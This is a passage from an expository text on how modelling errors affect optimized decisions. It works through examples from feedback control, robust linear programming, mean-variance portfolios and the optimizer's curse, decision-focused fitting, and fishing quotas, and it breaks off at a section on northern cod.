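One of the interest-rate rules that Levin and Williams tested produced swings that grew without limit in a model other than the one it was designed for. Feedback controllers can fail in the same way, because a small error in the model can make each correction add to the deviation it should remove. Linear programs, which planners use to allocate materials, machines and workers, can fail without any such build-up, because the optimum leaves no slack in some constraints and a tiny error in the data can push the plan past them.

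### Feedback control with a quadratic cost

A linear-quadratic problem describes a system by its state x, a list of quantities such as an aircraft's pitch and speed, expressed as deviations from their targets. At each step the controller chooses an action u, and the state changes according to

next x = Ax + Bu + noise,

where A and B are tables of coefficients. Each step has a cost that is quadratic in the deviations and in the control effort, and the aim is the lowest average cost over the long run. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Control System Design*, list the space programme and aircraft design among the uses of this method, and note that good models are often available there.

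Take a single deviation that doubles at every step if left alone, so that next x = 2x + u + noise. Let the noise have a variance of 1, and let each step cost x² + u². Suppose a deviation of x now will add Px² to present and future costs, for some number P. The best action minimizes

x² + u² + P(2x + u)²,

which is this step's cost plus the later cost of the deviation passed on. Setting the slope to zero gives u = −2Px/(1 + P). With that action the total has to equal Px², which requires P = 1 + 4P/(1 + P). So P is 4.24 and the best action is u = −1.62x. Each step then leaves 38 per cent of the deviation, and the average cost is 4.24. With many variables the same reasoning leads to a matrix equation for P, the Riccati equation, which computers solve quickly.

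Now suppose the model understates the growth factor and overstates the effect of the control by the same amount. With an error of 0.1, for example, the model is next x = 1.9x + 1.1u + noise. The controller computed from it acts too weakly on the true system:

| Error in each coefficient | Excess cost by the quadratic formula | Actual excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
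| 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 19 |
| 1/3 | 4.4 | unlimited |

The excess-loss formula is accurate for small errors. At an error of one third, the computed action is u = −x, which only cancels the growth, so the deviation never shrinks and all new noise adds to it.

### Doyle's counterexample

That system can tolerate large errors in its model, partly because the controller measures the whole state. By the 1970s, engineers had proved a general guarantee for controllers that measure the whole state, act continuously and use the usual form of cost function. The system stays stable if the actuator (the motor or valve that carries out the action) has at least half its modelled strength, with no upper limit.

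Most controllers measure only part of the state and estimate the rest with a Kalman filter, which uses measurements to correct the model's predictions. If the noise follows a bell curve, the best controller applies the usual linear rule to these estimates. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that such controllers have no guaranteed tolerance for errors in the model.

Doyle's system has two state variables, and the controller measures only the first:

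rate of change of x₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

rate of change of x₂ = x₂ + u + w

measurement = x₁ + v

Here w is a disturbance of intensity σ and v is measurement noise of intensity 1. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², where q is the weight on deviations. The best controller sets u to −f times the estimated sum of x₁ and x₂, with f = 2 + √(4 + q). The filter corrects both estimates by d times the difference between the measurement and its predicted value, with d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

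Suppose the true actuator is m times as strong as the model assumes. Doyle showed that the system can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(df).

With q and σ both equal to 1, the system becomes unstable if the actuator is 5.6 per cent stronger than modelled or about 8 per cent weaker. With q and σ at 9,600, f and d are both 100, and an actuator 0.01 per cent stronger than modelled makes the system unstable. Larger values of q and σ bring the tolerance arbitrarily close to zero. If the controller could measure both variables, the same f of 100 would keep the system stable with an actuator at any strength above one fiftieth of its modelled value.

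The filter causes the problem because it predicts the effect of each action from the modelled actuator strength. If the actuator is stronger than modelled, the filter's estimates are wrong by an amount that grows with the action, and the controller bases its next action on those estimates. High values of f and d amplify the error as it passes around the loop. Doyle remarks that engineers often raised q and σ as an informal way to make a design less sensitive, but in this example raising them makes it more sensitive.

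The controller remains fragile even if the disturbance enters only x₂, where the control acts, rather than both variables in exactly the same way. With q and σ at 1, the actuator still has to stay between about 0.91 and 1.08 times its modelled strength. Doyle suggested designing the filter for fictitious noise, which makes its estimates worse but the controller more tolerant. If the filter assumes an enormous disturbance entering through x₂, the range widens to between 0.47 and 167 times the modelled strength. This deliberate error in one part of the problem protects against an unintended error in another, as did the altered weights that Orphanides and Williams gave their central bank.

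### The squared-error bound

Doyle's result rules out a tolerance common to all such controllers, but each system still has some tolerance of its own. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, studied modelling errors within that tolerance. Their designer estimates A and B, then computes the best controller as if the estimates were exact. If ε is small enough and neither estimate is off by more than ε, the excess cost is at most a constant times ε².

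For a system whose whole state the controller measures, their bound is

excess cost ≤ 200σ²n · G⁹ · τ²/(1 − γ²) · s²,

and it holds whenever the right-hand side is below σ². Here σ² is the variance of the noise and n is the number of controls. G is one plus the size of the largest matrix in the problem, γ is the fraction of a deviation that survives each step under the best control, and τ allows for deviations that grow for a while before they die away. The last quantity, s, limits the error in the Riccati solution P. It is proportional to ε when ε is small, which makes the whole bound proportional to ε².

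The proof follows the logic of the excess-loss formula. A small error in A and B causes a proportionate error in P, and so in the controller. The excess cost is then quadratic in the controller's error, as long as the controller keeps the system stable. Mania and colleagues also proved a squared-error bound for controllers that rely on a Kalman filter. This is consistent with Doyle's example because the constant, and the error at which the bound stops applying, depend on the system, and no single pair of values works for all systems. For example, if a system doesn't settle by itself and the control has a tiny effect on it, estimating that effect as zero is only a tiny error, but no controller can stabilize the resulting model.

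### A design that allows for model error

An alternative is to build the likely error into the design. Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, estimate the model from experiments, estimate how far off it might be, and then look for a controller that works for every system within that range. For any controller, they compute a number h that limits how strongly the loop can amplify the model's errors. If h is below 1, the true system is stable, and the square root of its cost is at most

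(square root of the cost in the model) ÷ (1 − h).

The robust design minimizes this ratio, so it accepts a higher cost in the model in return for a smaller h. As Mania and colleagues restate the result, the guarantee is

excess cost ≤ 10(1 + K)ΨJ · ε + terms in ε²,

for any ε up to 1/(5(1 + K)Ψ). J is the lowest possible cost, K is the size of the best controller's response, and Ψ is the most that the system under that controller can amplify a disturbance. Both guarantees assume linear dynamics with fixed coefficients, independent bell-curve noise, full measurement of the state and known cost weights. A system that wears out, or that behaves differently at large deviations, falls outside both.

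An estimated model's error shrinks with the square root of the number of experiments, so running four times as many halves the bound on the robust design's excess cost and quarters the bound on the plain design's. But the plain design's bound holds only for much smaller errors. In the one-variable example, it requires errors below 0.00004, while the robust design's bound holds for errors up to 0.047. The plain controller actually keeps the system stable for any errors below one third. The bounds are therefore useful for judging how excess cost shrinks as models improve, but they greatly underestimate how much error a real controller can tolerate.

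Dean and colleagues also ran simulations on a slightly unstable system with three state variables, repeating the procedure 100 times with fresh data. Even after 60 experiments, the plain controller stabilized the true system in only about 80 of the 100 runs. When it did, it often had a lower cost than the robust controllers. The designer gets no automatic warning when a plain controller will fail to stabilize the system, though separate tests for stability exist. The robust procedure does give a warning, because it finds no solution when the uncertainty is too large.

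In these simulations, a third design did better than the fully robust one. It minimized the cost in the model, considering only controllers that stabilize every system in the range. Its excess cost was nearly ten times lower than that of the design that minimized the worst-case ratio. Mania and colleagues explain that when the estimates are good, the stability requirement no longer restricts the choice, and the procedure returns the plain controller.

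### Linear programs and the NETLIB test

A linear program minimizes a weighted sum of the decisions, called the cost, subject to limits on other weighted sums of them. The cost has the same slope everywhere, so it has no minimum inside the permitted region, and the best plan lies on the boundary, usually at a corner. That plan therefore leaves no margin on some of the limits.

In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) tested how much this matters in practice on 90 problems from NETLIB, a library of problems for testing software. They first solved each problem as given. Many of the coefficients are numbers like 8.598819, which probably come from measurements or forecasts. They treated these as uncertain, but treated simple fractions and any coefficients in equations as exact. They then changed the uncertain coefficients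 at random by up to 0.01 per cent and checked whether the original solutions still met the constraints.

In 13 of the 90 problems, the plan broke at least one limit by more than 50 per cent of the limit's value. In six of these the violation was over 100 per cent, and in a problem named PILOT4 it reached 210,000 per cent.

*Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) prints one of PILOT4's 410 constraints in full, which shows how such figures arise. The constraint requires a weighted sum to be at least 23.4. In the computed plan, one variable adds 104,958 and seven others subtract 104,935, leaving exactly 23.4. If the true coefficients of those seven are 0.1 per cent larger in magnitude, the sum falls by 105, about 450 per cent of the required amount. With random errors of up to 0.1 per cent, the plan breaks the constraint half the time, and 18 per cent of the time it falls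 short by more than 150 per cent of the required amount.

These percentages overstate the damage in one respect. A shortfall of 105 is large compared with 23.4 but small compared with flows of 105,000, so a real plant might absorb it, depending on what the constraint represents.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski recomputed the plans to satisfy every uncertain limit for any errors of up to 0.1 per cent, ten times the size used in the test. This raised the cost by less than 1 per cent in every problem. The programs evidently had other plans that were almost as good and did not depend on large quantities cancelling exactly.

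### Sharp minima and cliffs

A loss can rise very steeply even when there is no critical size of error at which the system breaks. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, design an antenna of 40 rings by choosing a weight for each ring so that the combined signal comes as close as possible to a target pattern. The typical distance from the target is 0.014 at the computed optimum. It rises to between 0.17 and 0.89 if the weights are off by up to 0.1 per cent, and to between 2.9 and 19.6 if they are off by up to 2 per cent. Making the errors 20 times larger increases the squared distance roughly 400-fold, as the excess-loss formula predicts.

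A cliff is a displacement at which the loss jumps or becomes infinite. The one-variable controller's loss has a smooth minimum with a cliff some distance away. The curvature at the minimum describes the loss well for small errors but does not show where the cliff is. The quadratic formula predicts an excess loss of only 4.4 at the error that makes the true loss infinite. The designer therefore needs a separate estimate of the distance to instability, and reducing the model error below that distance removes the danger of failure.

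The computed optimum of a linear program lies on the boundary of the feasible region. If errors are equally likely to be positive or negative, the plan violates a binding constraint half the time, however small the errors are. Better data reduce the size of the violation but not its probability. When any violation is fatal, the planner has to leave a margin between the plan and the constraint.

Some limits, however, can be exceeded slightly with only a small loss. A factory that runs out of working hours, for example, may be able to pay for overtime. The loss then has a kink at the limit instead of a sudden jump. The planner can include the price of overtime in the program, and would waste money by treating the limit as absolute.

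### The price of robustness

The simplest protection, which Allen Soyster proposed in 1973, assumes that every uncertain coefficient takes its worst value at once. In *The Price of Robustness*, Bertsimas and Sim (2004) let the planner choose how many coefficients in each constraint may be wrong at once. The plan must then satisfy the constraint under the worst selection of that many errors. The problem remains a linear program, and the chosen number determines how much profit the planner gives up for safety.

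Suppose a workshop makes x batches of one product and y of another, and earns 1 per batch. It has 12 machine hours and 12 hours of labour:

machine: 2x + y ≤ 12

labour: x + 2y ≤ 12

The best plan is four batches of each, which uses all the hours and earns 8. Now let each of the four coefficients be wrong by up to 10 per cent. To guard against one error per constraint, the machine limit has to hold both as 2.2x + y ≤ 12 and as 2x + 1.1y ≤ 12, and likewise for labour. To guard against two errors, it has to hold as 2.2x + 1.1y ≤ 12. If the errors are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in their range, the plans compare as follows:

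| Errors guarded against in each constraint | Batches of each product | Profit | Chance that both limits hold | Worst overrun, in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 8 | 25% | 1.2 |
| One | 3.75 | 7.5 | 88% | 0.375 |
| Two | 3.64 | 7.27 | 100% | 0 |

The price of robustness is a fall in profit of 6 per cent for the middle plan and 9 per cent for full protection. The best plan depends on the cost of breaking a limit. If a failure costs less than about 0.8, the unprotected plan has the highest average profit, even though it fails three times out of four. The middle plan is best if a failure costs between about 0.8 and about 1.9, and full protection is best above that.

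The saving over full protection grows with the number of coefficients, because many independent errors seldom all go the wrong way. Bertsimas and Sim proved that if the errors in a constraint's n uncertain coefficients are independent and symmetric, guarding against k of them keeps the probability of a violation below exp(−k²/2n). With 100 coefficients, guarding against 30 errors gives a bound of about 1 per cent. This result requires the errors to be independent. If one faulty instrument produced all 100 coefficients, they could all be wrong in the same direction, and guarding against 30 errors might do little to prevent a violation.

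Robustness worsens the nominal result more in Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's antenna problem than in the NETLIB problems. Another version of the antenna design minimizes stray signal outside the main beam. The computed optimum has a stray level of 0.018, which rises to between 97 and 536 when the weights are off by up to 0.1 per cent. A design that guards against every combination of such errors has a level of about 0.11. One that ignores very unlikely combinations has a level of 0.065, and stays below 0.072 even with errors of up to 2 per cent. Although 0.065 is more than three times the computed optimum, no one could build an antenna precise enough to achieve 0.018. In a third problem, a framework of thin bars, a stray load of 1 per cent of the main one made the optimal structure bend 17 times as much as the main load did. A robust design was only 0.2 per cent less stiff.

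All of these methods protect only against errors within a range chosen in advance. Ben-Tal and colleagues explicitly assume that the decision-maker is responsible for the results only if the true data fall inside the range. A plan that is safe against errors of 0.1 per cent may fail at 1 per cent. The range also usually surrounds a single estimate, a weakness that info-gap analysis shares.

One could instead assign probabilities to the errors and require the plan to satisfy its limits with, say, 99 per cent probability. Ben-Tal and colleagues accept this when the same situation recurs many times, as in a call centre, and the distribution is easy to identify. For a single problem such as PILOT4, they argue, nobody knows how the true coefficients are distributed around the recorded ones. They also doubt that a probability of success means much to someone who can take the gamble only once, such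 as a person relying on a pension fund. Choosing a range also takes judgement, but it requires less information than specifying a full distribution. A cautious planner can also simply widen the range, as engineers add 30 to 50 per cent to the thickness of a bridge's bars.

Many later versions of the method let planners leave some decisions until after they learn the data, which reduces the performance lost to protection. *Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2006) surveys extensions of the basic method, including its links to probability-based limits and its use in controlling linear systems.

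Their 2002 paper had already applied the method to keeping a system stable when its coefficients lie anywhere within given ranges. Finding a controller with a single proof of stability for every system within those ranges is computationally intractable in general, but an approximate method comes close. If it finds no controller for the given ranges, then none with such a proof exists for ranges 1.57 times as wide.

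Research on linear-quadratic control has turned to how much data a designer needs. Many learning methods improve a controller that already stabilizes the system, but do not address how to find that controller safely. *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Regulator Without Initial Stability* (2025) covers the case in which the designer has no such controller.

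## Investment portfolios computed from estimated returns

Computed portfolios often do badly because the best division of money among assets depends heavily on their expected returns, which are hard to estimate from past data. This happens even though the investor's loss is smooth and quadratic, without the abrupt increase seen in Doyle's control problem.

The economist Harry Markowitz introduced the standard method, mean-variance optimization, in 1952. Let μ be the list of expected returns over and above a safe interest rate. Let Σ be the table of variances and covariances, which describes how widely each return varies and how closely the returns move together. The investor chooses the holdings x that maximize

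xᵀμ − (γ/2)xᵀΣx,

where γ measures aversion to risk. The solution is x = (1/γ)Σ⁻¹μ, and dividing each holding by the sum of them all gives the portfolio's weights. A weight can be negative, in which case the investor borrows the asset, sells it and puts the money into the others. The quantity to maximize is the certainty-equivalent return, the safe return that the investor would accept instead of the risky one.

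### Two nearly identical assets

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, give an example of two assets, each with an expected return of 8 per cent a year and a standard deviation of 20 per cent. Their correlation is 0.99, so they almost always move together. The best portfolio puts half the money in each. If the investor wrongly estimates the first asset's expected return at 9 per cent, the computed weights are 635 per cent in the first asset and −535 per cent in the second.

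For an investor with γ = 2, the results in per cent a year are:

| Portfolio | Expected return | Volatility | Certainty-equivalent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 8.0 | 19.9 | 4.0 |
| Computed weights, according to the estimates | 14.4 | 25.9 | 7.6 |
| Computed weights, in reality | 8.0 | 25.9 | 1.3 |

The weights move so far because the loss is almost flat in one direction. If s is the sum of the two holdings and d the difference between them, the variance of the portfolio is

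0.0398s² + 0.0002d².

The curvature is about 200 times greater for the sum than for the difference. Risk therefore does little to limit the difference, which depends almost entirely on the estimated gap between the two returns. The investor will overreact to an error in that estimate, just as the firm with a flat cost curve overreacted to a misjudged price.

With a correlation of 0.9, the same one-point mistake would produce weights of 106 and −6 per cent and lower the certainty-equivalent return by a quarter of a point. The loss rises to 2.7 points at a correlation of 0.99 and to 28 points at 0.999. A mistake about returns lowers the certainty-equivalent return more when the assets are more alike, even though the choice between them should then matter less.

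If the first asset's true expected return is 9 per cent, the extreme portfolio is correct and has an expected return of 14.4 per cent. If instead the first asset returns 8 per cent and the second 9, the portfolio's expected return is only 2.6 per cent.

Errors as large as the one in this example are common, although DeMiguel and colleagues call the example extreme. With ten years of data on these two assets, the standard error of the difference between their average returns is 0.9 percentage points.

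### The optimizer's curse

The investor in the example expects a return of 14.4 per cent and gets 8. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that such disappointment is systematic. Even if the estimates of several options are right on average, the highest estimate tends to be too high, because overestimating an option makes it more likely to rank first.

In the simplest case, an analyst chooses among three options, each worth exactly 0. The analyst's estimate of each value has an independent error drawn from a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the estimates are 0.4, −0.7 and 1.1, for example, the analyst picks the third option, expects 1.1 and gets 0. Over many rounds, the highest estimate averages 0.85. It exceeds the true value seven times out of eight, because it is too low only when all three estimates are. With ten options, the average would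 be 1.54.

None of these choices causes any excess loss, since all the options are equally good. The curse is an error in the forecast of what the chosen option will deliver, and it can occur even when the decision is good. It is weaker when one option is clearly better, because errors then seldom affect the choice. The disappointment averages 0.56 with two equally good options, but only 0.06 if one is worth 3 more than the other. In 2007, Smith and Winkler corrected their own figures for options of unequal value, which a fault in their simulation had distorted, but the pattern remained.

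The choice itself gets worse when some estimates are noisier than others, because a noisy estimate is more likely to be the highest. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and pulls noisy estimates further. Suppose the values of options of this type have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of 2 with a standard error of 2 shrinks to 0.4, while an estimate of 1 with a standard error of 0.5 shrinks only to 0.8, so the second option now ranks higher. If all the estimates were equally noisy, the adjustment would lower the analyst's expectations but not change the ranking.

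Researchers often forget the winner's curse when they report how well a computed policy would do. Bastani (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions published over ten years in *Management Science*. In all but two, the researchers estimated a model from data and then used a model of the same kind to calculate the policy's benefit. Their defences included accurate models, randomized data, a correct model family and splitting the data into separate samples. Bastani shows that the reported benefit can be large and spurious even when all of these hold.

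For portfolios, the inflation and the loss have simple formulas. The Sharpe ratio of a portfolio is its average return above the safe rate divided by its volatility. Let S be the highest monthly Sharpe ratio attainable with N assets, and suppose the investor knows the covariances but estimates the expected returns from M months of data. The true optimum has a certainty-equivalent return of S²/2γ. On average, the computed portfolio appears to offer

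(S² + N/M) ÷ 2γ

and really offers

(S² − N/M) ÷ 2γ.

The errors therefore raise the forecast by as much as they lower the result. The excess loss is N/(2γM), and the disappointment is twice that. Both grow with the number of assets because each asset adds another expected return to estimate.

### Fourteen strategies against equal weights

An investor can avoid estimation by putting 1/N of the money into each of N assets. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), DeMiguel and colleagues compared this rule with 14 optimizing strategies on seven sets of monthly returns. The data included sectors of the American stock market, national stock indexes and groups of American shares sorted by company size and by book value relative to price. For the main results, they estimated returns and covariances from the previous 120 months, computed the portfolio weights and recorded the following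 month's return. They then moved the window forward a month and repeated the procedure.

Apart from plain mean-variance optimization, most of the strategies were designed to limit the effect of estimation error. Some shrank the estimated returns towards a common value or towards the predictions of a theory of asset prices. Others minimized the variance without using expected returns, prohibited negative weights, or combined two portfolios.

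The 2006 draft gives these monthly Sharpe ratios for plain optimization:

| Assets | Optimum for the whole period, with hindsight | Computed from the previous 120 months | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| American sectors | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| National indexes | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| Sorted American shares and four factor portfolios | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

The hindsight column overstates what optimization could have achieved, because the same returns were used to choose the weights and to score them. The other two columns don't have this bias, and of those two, equal weights have the higher ratio in each row. The computed weights were often absurd. For the national data, the hindsight optimum put −505 per cent in the world index, and the weight computed month by month ranged from about −80,000 to +256,000 per cent.

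None of the 14 strategies was consistently better than equal weights in Sharpe ratio, certainty-equivalent return or amount of trading. The most common Bayesian correction helped only slightly, because its weights were still close to the uncorrected ones. The strategies that did best mostly ignored expected returns. Minimizing variance without negative weights gave a higher Sharpe ratio than equal weights in four of the six datasets that the draft reports, but most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

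The formula for the computed portfolio gives the amount of data that optimization would need. Equal weights with a Sharpe ratio of E can offer at most E²/2γ, so the optimizer wins on average only if

M > N ÷ (S² − E²).

DeMiguel and colleagues take S as 0.15 and E as 0.12 for the American stock market. With 25 assets, the optimizer then needs about 3,100 months of data, or more than 250 years, and with 50 assets about twice that. Estimating the covariances as well raises these figures only a little. More data would help only if the market stayed the same throughout.

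The amount of data required depends mainly on how much better the true optimum is than equal weights. If S were 0.4 and E were 0.2, a little over 200 months would be enough for 25 assets. In one of their simulated markets, equal weights had a Sharpe ratio of 0.145 and the optimum had one of 0.148, so 25 assets would have required some 29,000 months. When they made individual assets much riskier, the Sharpe ratio of equal weights over ten assets fell to 0.084, and plain optimization did better with 360 months of data.

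### Whether the test was fair to optimization

Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, blame the forecasts instead of the optimizer. A short window of past returns can imply that cash will outperform shares merely because it did over the past five years, and no sensible investor would act on that forecast. They built more than 50,000 optimized portfolios from 13 datasets and set expected returns in three simple ways: the same return for every asset, which amounts to minimizing the variance; a fixed premium for each asset, estimated from a long period before the test began; and the average of all the data available so far. The optimized portfolios usually outperformed equal weights.

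The criticism only partly applies to DeMiguel and colleagues. Their main test used ten years of data, but the optimizing strategies improved only slightly when they let the window grow over time. They also included strategies that minimize variance. But both groups attribute most of the poor performance to expected returns estimated from recent data. Kritzman and colleagues replace those estimates with stable assumptions and keep the estimated covariances, because past data are more informative about them.

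Kirby and Ostdiek (2012), in *It's All in the Timing*, object that the test concentrated on portfolios with high estimation risk and extreme turnover. The formula for the weights divides by the sum of the holdings, which is small in the two-asset example because the long and short positions nearly cancel. The weights are therefore huge. An investor who aimed for an ordinary rate of return would not hold such a portfolio. Kirby and Ostdiek found that mean-variance optimization often did better than equal weights, though trading costs could erase the advantage. DeMiguel and colleagues had also let the investor keep some money in the safe asset, which avoids the division, and reported similar results.

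Kirby and Ostdiek proposed rules that ignore correlations and so need little trading. One rule sets each asset's weight in proportion to its estimated return divided by its variance. In the two-asset example, the same one-point mistake leads to weights of 53 and 47 per cent under this rule. The rule gives up the gains from exploiting correlations, but it removes the flat direction along which the mistake moved the computed optimum so far. They report that their rules beat equal weights even when trading is expensive.

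Earlier papers reported that 13 optimizing rules did better than equal weights. Li retested the rules on 6,000 randomly drawn sets of shares and found them significantly better in at most 10 per cent of the sets. They may also have been better in some of the others. Over 20 years, the standard error of one strategy's monthly Sharpe ratio is about 0.06, so a test can easily miss a moderate advantage.

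Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the original comparison with data up to 2023 and deducted trading costs. No strategy beat equal weights on every dataset, but more strategies beat equal weights on some datasets than in the original study. For the sorted shares with four factor portfolios, plain optimization had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42, compared with 0.19 for equal weights. But its certainty-equivalent return was lower, at 0.3 per cent a month compared with 0.8, because the Sharpe ratio does not reflect a portfolio's total risk. On the industry data, the certainty-equivalent return of plain optimization was −142 per cent a month.

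Kritzman and colleagues repeated their defence of optimization in a 2025 article, arguing that equal weighting treats all information about returns and risks as worthless. It does, but that is a poor reason to reject the rule when the information is bad enough. Their case is stronger for investors who have information that isn't in past returns. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, found that even modest forecasting ability makes mean-variance optimization worthwhile, and that investors with this ability gain from considering more assets.

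An investor without that ability may do better to consider fewer assets. According to the formula above, adding an asset helps only if it raises S² by more than 1/M. With 120 months of data this threshold is 0.0083, over a third of the S² that DeMiguel and colleagues assume for the whole American market. Lassance, Vanderveken and Vrins (2025), in *Optimal Portfolio Size under Parameter Uncertainty*, use this trade-off to calculate how many assets to include before they optimize any weights. The resulting portfolios did better than the same strategies applied to every available asset. The 2009 finding therefore still holds for plain optimization with many estimated returns, but some strategies now appear to beat equal weights, most convincingly those that use fewer estimates or better forecasts.

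### Fitting the model to the decision

Every strategy so far that uses a fitted model estimates the model first and then optimizes. Estimation favors parameters that describe the data well, even in ways that don't affect the decision. Decision-focused fitting, also called integrated estimation and optimization, instead chooses the parameters whose decisions would have had the lowest loss on past data.

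Suppose a seller pays 5 for each unit left over and 1 for each unit short. The best order is the level that demand falls below one time in six. The seller models demand as a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, but demand actually has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. With plenty of data, a seller who estimates the mean first finds the correct value of 10 and orders 9.03. The optimal order is 7.10, and ordering 9.03 instead raises the average cost from 4.5 to 5.6. Decision-focused fitting gives a mean of 8.07, which describes demand less accurately but leads to the optimal order because the error in the mean cancels the error in the standard deviation.

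If the model is right and the standard deviation is 1, estimating first is better. The average of past demand uses every observation efficiently, whereas the decision-focused order depends on where the lowest sixth of the observations ends, and its excess loss is about 2.2 times as large. With 100 observations, estimating first remains better as long as the true standard deviation is no more than about 11 per cent above or below 1. With 10,000 observations this margin shrinks to about 1 per cent, because there is less sampling noise and so a smaller error in the model is enough to cancel the advantage.

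A slight misspecification can therefore reverse the ranking of the methods once there is enough data. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) proves this for unlimited data. When the model family contains the truth, estimating first is best, decision-focused fitting comes next, and the model-free method, which relies on past data alone, is last. When the family doesn't contain the truth, the order is the exact opposite. (In the seller's problem, with one parameter and one order, the last two methods coincide.)

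Under the 2023 theorem, the ranking of estimating first and decision-focused fitting reverses as soon as the model is even slightly wrong, so the theorem is of little use to someone with a finite sample and a nearly correct model. Elmachtoub and colleagues replaced this abrupt reversal with a gradual one. In finite samples, estimating first carries less risk of a very large regret than decision-focused fitting when the model is nearly correct, but more when the model is clearly wrong.

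Lan and colleagues showed that the ranking of the methods depends on how large the misspecification is relative to the noise in the data. When the two are of similar size, no method is best in general. Estimating first has the least variance and the most bias, the model-free method has the least bias and the most variance, and decision-focused fitting falls between them on both. They also simulated a seller with several products whose average demands all depended on one unknown parameter. In those simulations, decision-focused fitting had the lowest regret when misspecification and noise were of similar size.

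Portfolios computed from ten years of returns are very noisy, so a different fitting method alone is unlikely to be enough. Decision-focused fitting still leaves sampling error, and it can't anticipate a change in the market. Tan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization*, point to a further problem when the objective is linear, as it is for an investor who maximizes expected return subject to limits on the weights. If negative positions aren't allowed and the forecasts for two assets are 8.1 and 8.0 per cent, the investor puts all the money into the first. If the first forecast is 7.9 per cent instead, all the money goes into the second.

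Tan and colleagues add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is equivalent to guarding against a range of errors in the forecast. They then fit the forecasting model for this cautious decision. With two assets and a penalty of (c/2) times the sum of squares, the first weight becomes

½ + (difference in forecast returns) ÷ 2c,

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. If c is 0.1, a one-point difference in forecast returns produces weights of 55 and 45 per cent. A larger c brings the portfolio closer to equal weights, which are therefore the limiting case of extreme caution about the forecasts.

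In tests on portfolio and transport problems, this method had the lowest loss or came close to it. It helped most when there was little data, when there were many decisions to make at once, or when the model was badly misspecified. Its forecasts were often less accurate than those of the methods it outperformed.

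## Fishing quotas and maximum sustainable yield

Errors in a fishing quota can build up, as they did in the feedback controllers, because a fleet that catches too much this year leaves fewer fish to breed. An investor with the wrong portfolio can start afresh the next month. How much quota errors build up depends largely on whether the manager sets the catch in tonnes or as a share of the stock.

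### The best catch in the logistic model

The logistic model describes a fish stock with two numbers. K is the biomass (total weight of fish) that the stock would reach without fishing, and r is the yearly growth rate of a very small stock. A stock with biomass B adds

rB(1 − B/K)

each year. A small stock adds little because few fish are breeding, and a stock near K adds little because food runs short. A fleet that catches exactly this surplus leaves the stock unchanged, so the surplus is also the sustainable yield. Its slope, r(1 − 2B/K), is zero at B = K/2. The yield there is rK/4, the maximum sustainable yield, and the fleet takes a share r/2 of the stock each year.

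Suppose K is 1 million tonnes and r is 0.4. The maximum sustainable yield is then 100,000 tonnes a year, which is 20 per cent of the best stock size of 500,000 tonnes. The yield curve is flat near its peak, so a stock 10 per cent above or below the best size yields only 1 per cent less, and one 20 per cent away yields 4 per cent less.

This flatness does not help when the catch is fixed. If the manager believes that r is 0.48, the computed quota is 120,000 tonnes. The stock cannot grow by that much in a year at any size, so it shrinks every year. Starting from 500,000 tonnes, it falls to 395,000 in five years and to 241,000 in ten, and in the fourteenth year there are too few fish left to fill the quota. The decline speeds up because a smaller stock grows by less each year.

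With the same error, a manager who sets a fixed fishing rate takes 24 per cent of the stock each year instead of 20. Because the catch falls with the stock, the stock settles at 400,000 tonnes and yields 96,000 tonnes a year.

| Overestimate of r | Fixed catch (tonnes) | Year in which the fish run out | Fixed rate | Long-run yield at that rate (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 110,000 | 22nd | 22% | 99,000 |
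| 20% | 120,000 | 14th | 24% | 96,000 |
| 50% | 150,000 | 8th | 30% | 75,000 |
| 100% | 200,000 | 5th | 40% | 0 |

Overestimating K raises the fixed catch in the same way but leaves the best rate, r/2, unchanged. However, a fixed rate requires a new estimate of the stock every year. Underestimating the stock by 20 per cent would be harmless, but if the estimate is 20 per cent too high, a fleet meant to take 20 per cent of the stock actually takes 24 per cent. The last two columns of the table therefore also apply to overestimates of the stock.

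The long-run yield equals the fixed catch up to the computed optimum of 100,000 tonnes and is zero for any larger catch. A quota of 100,000 tonnes is unsafe even if the optimum was computed correctly. If one bad year leaves the stock at 450,000 tonnes, the surplus falls to 99,000 and the stock keeps shrinking. With a quota of 96,000 tonnes, the stock can settle at 600,000 and will recover from any setback that leaves more than 400,000.

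A fixed fishing rate also has a threshold above which the stock collapses, and that threshold may be lower than the table suggests. Schijns, Froese and colleagues (2021), in *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada*, multiply logistic growth by 4B/K for any stock below a quarter of K, which reduces it because very small stocks may reproduce poorly. With this change, the stock in the example cannot survive a fishing rate above 30 per cent, so an overestimate of more than 50 per cent eventually destroys it.

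Researchers disagree about which type of rule is best in practice. In a literature review, Deroba (2009) found that the ranking depends on the objective and on whether the analysis includes errors in the estimated stock.

### Northern cod: a cautious target and a wrong estimate

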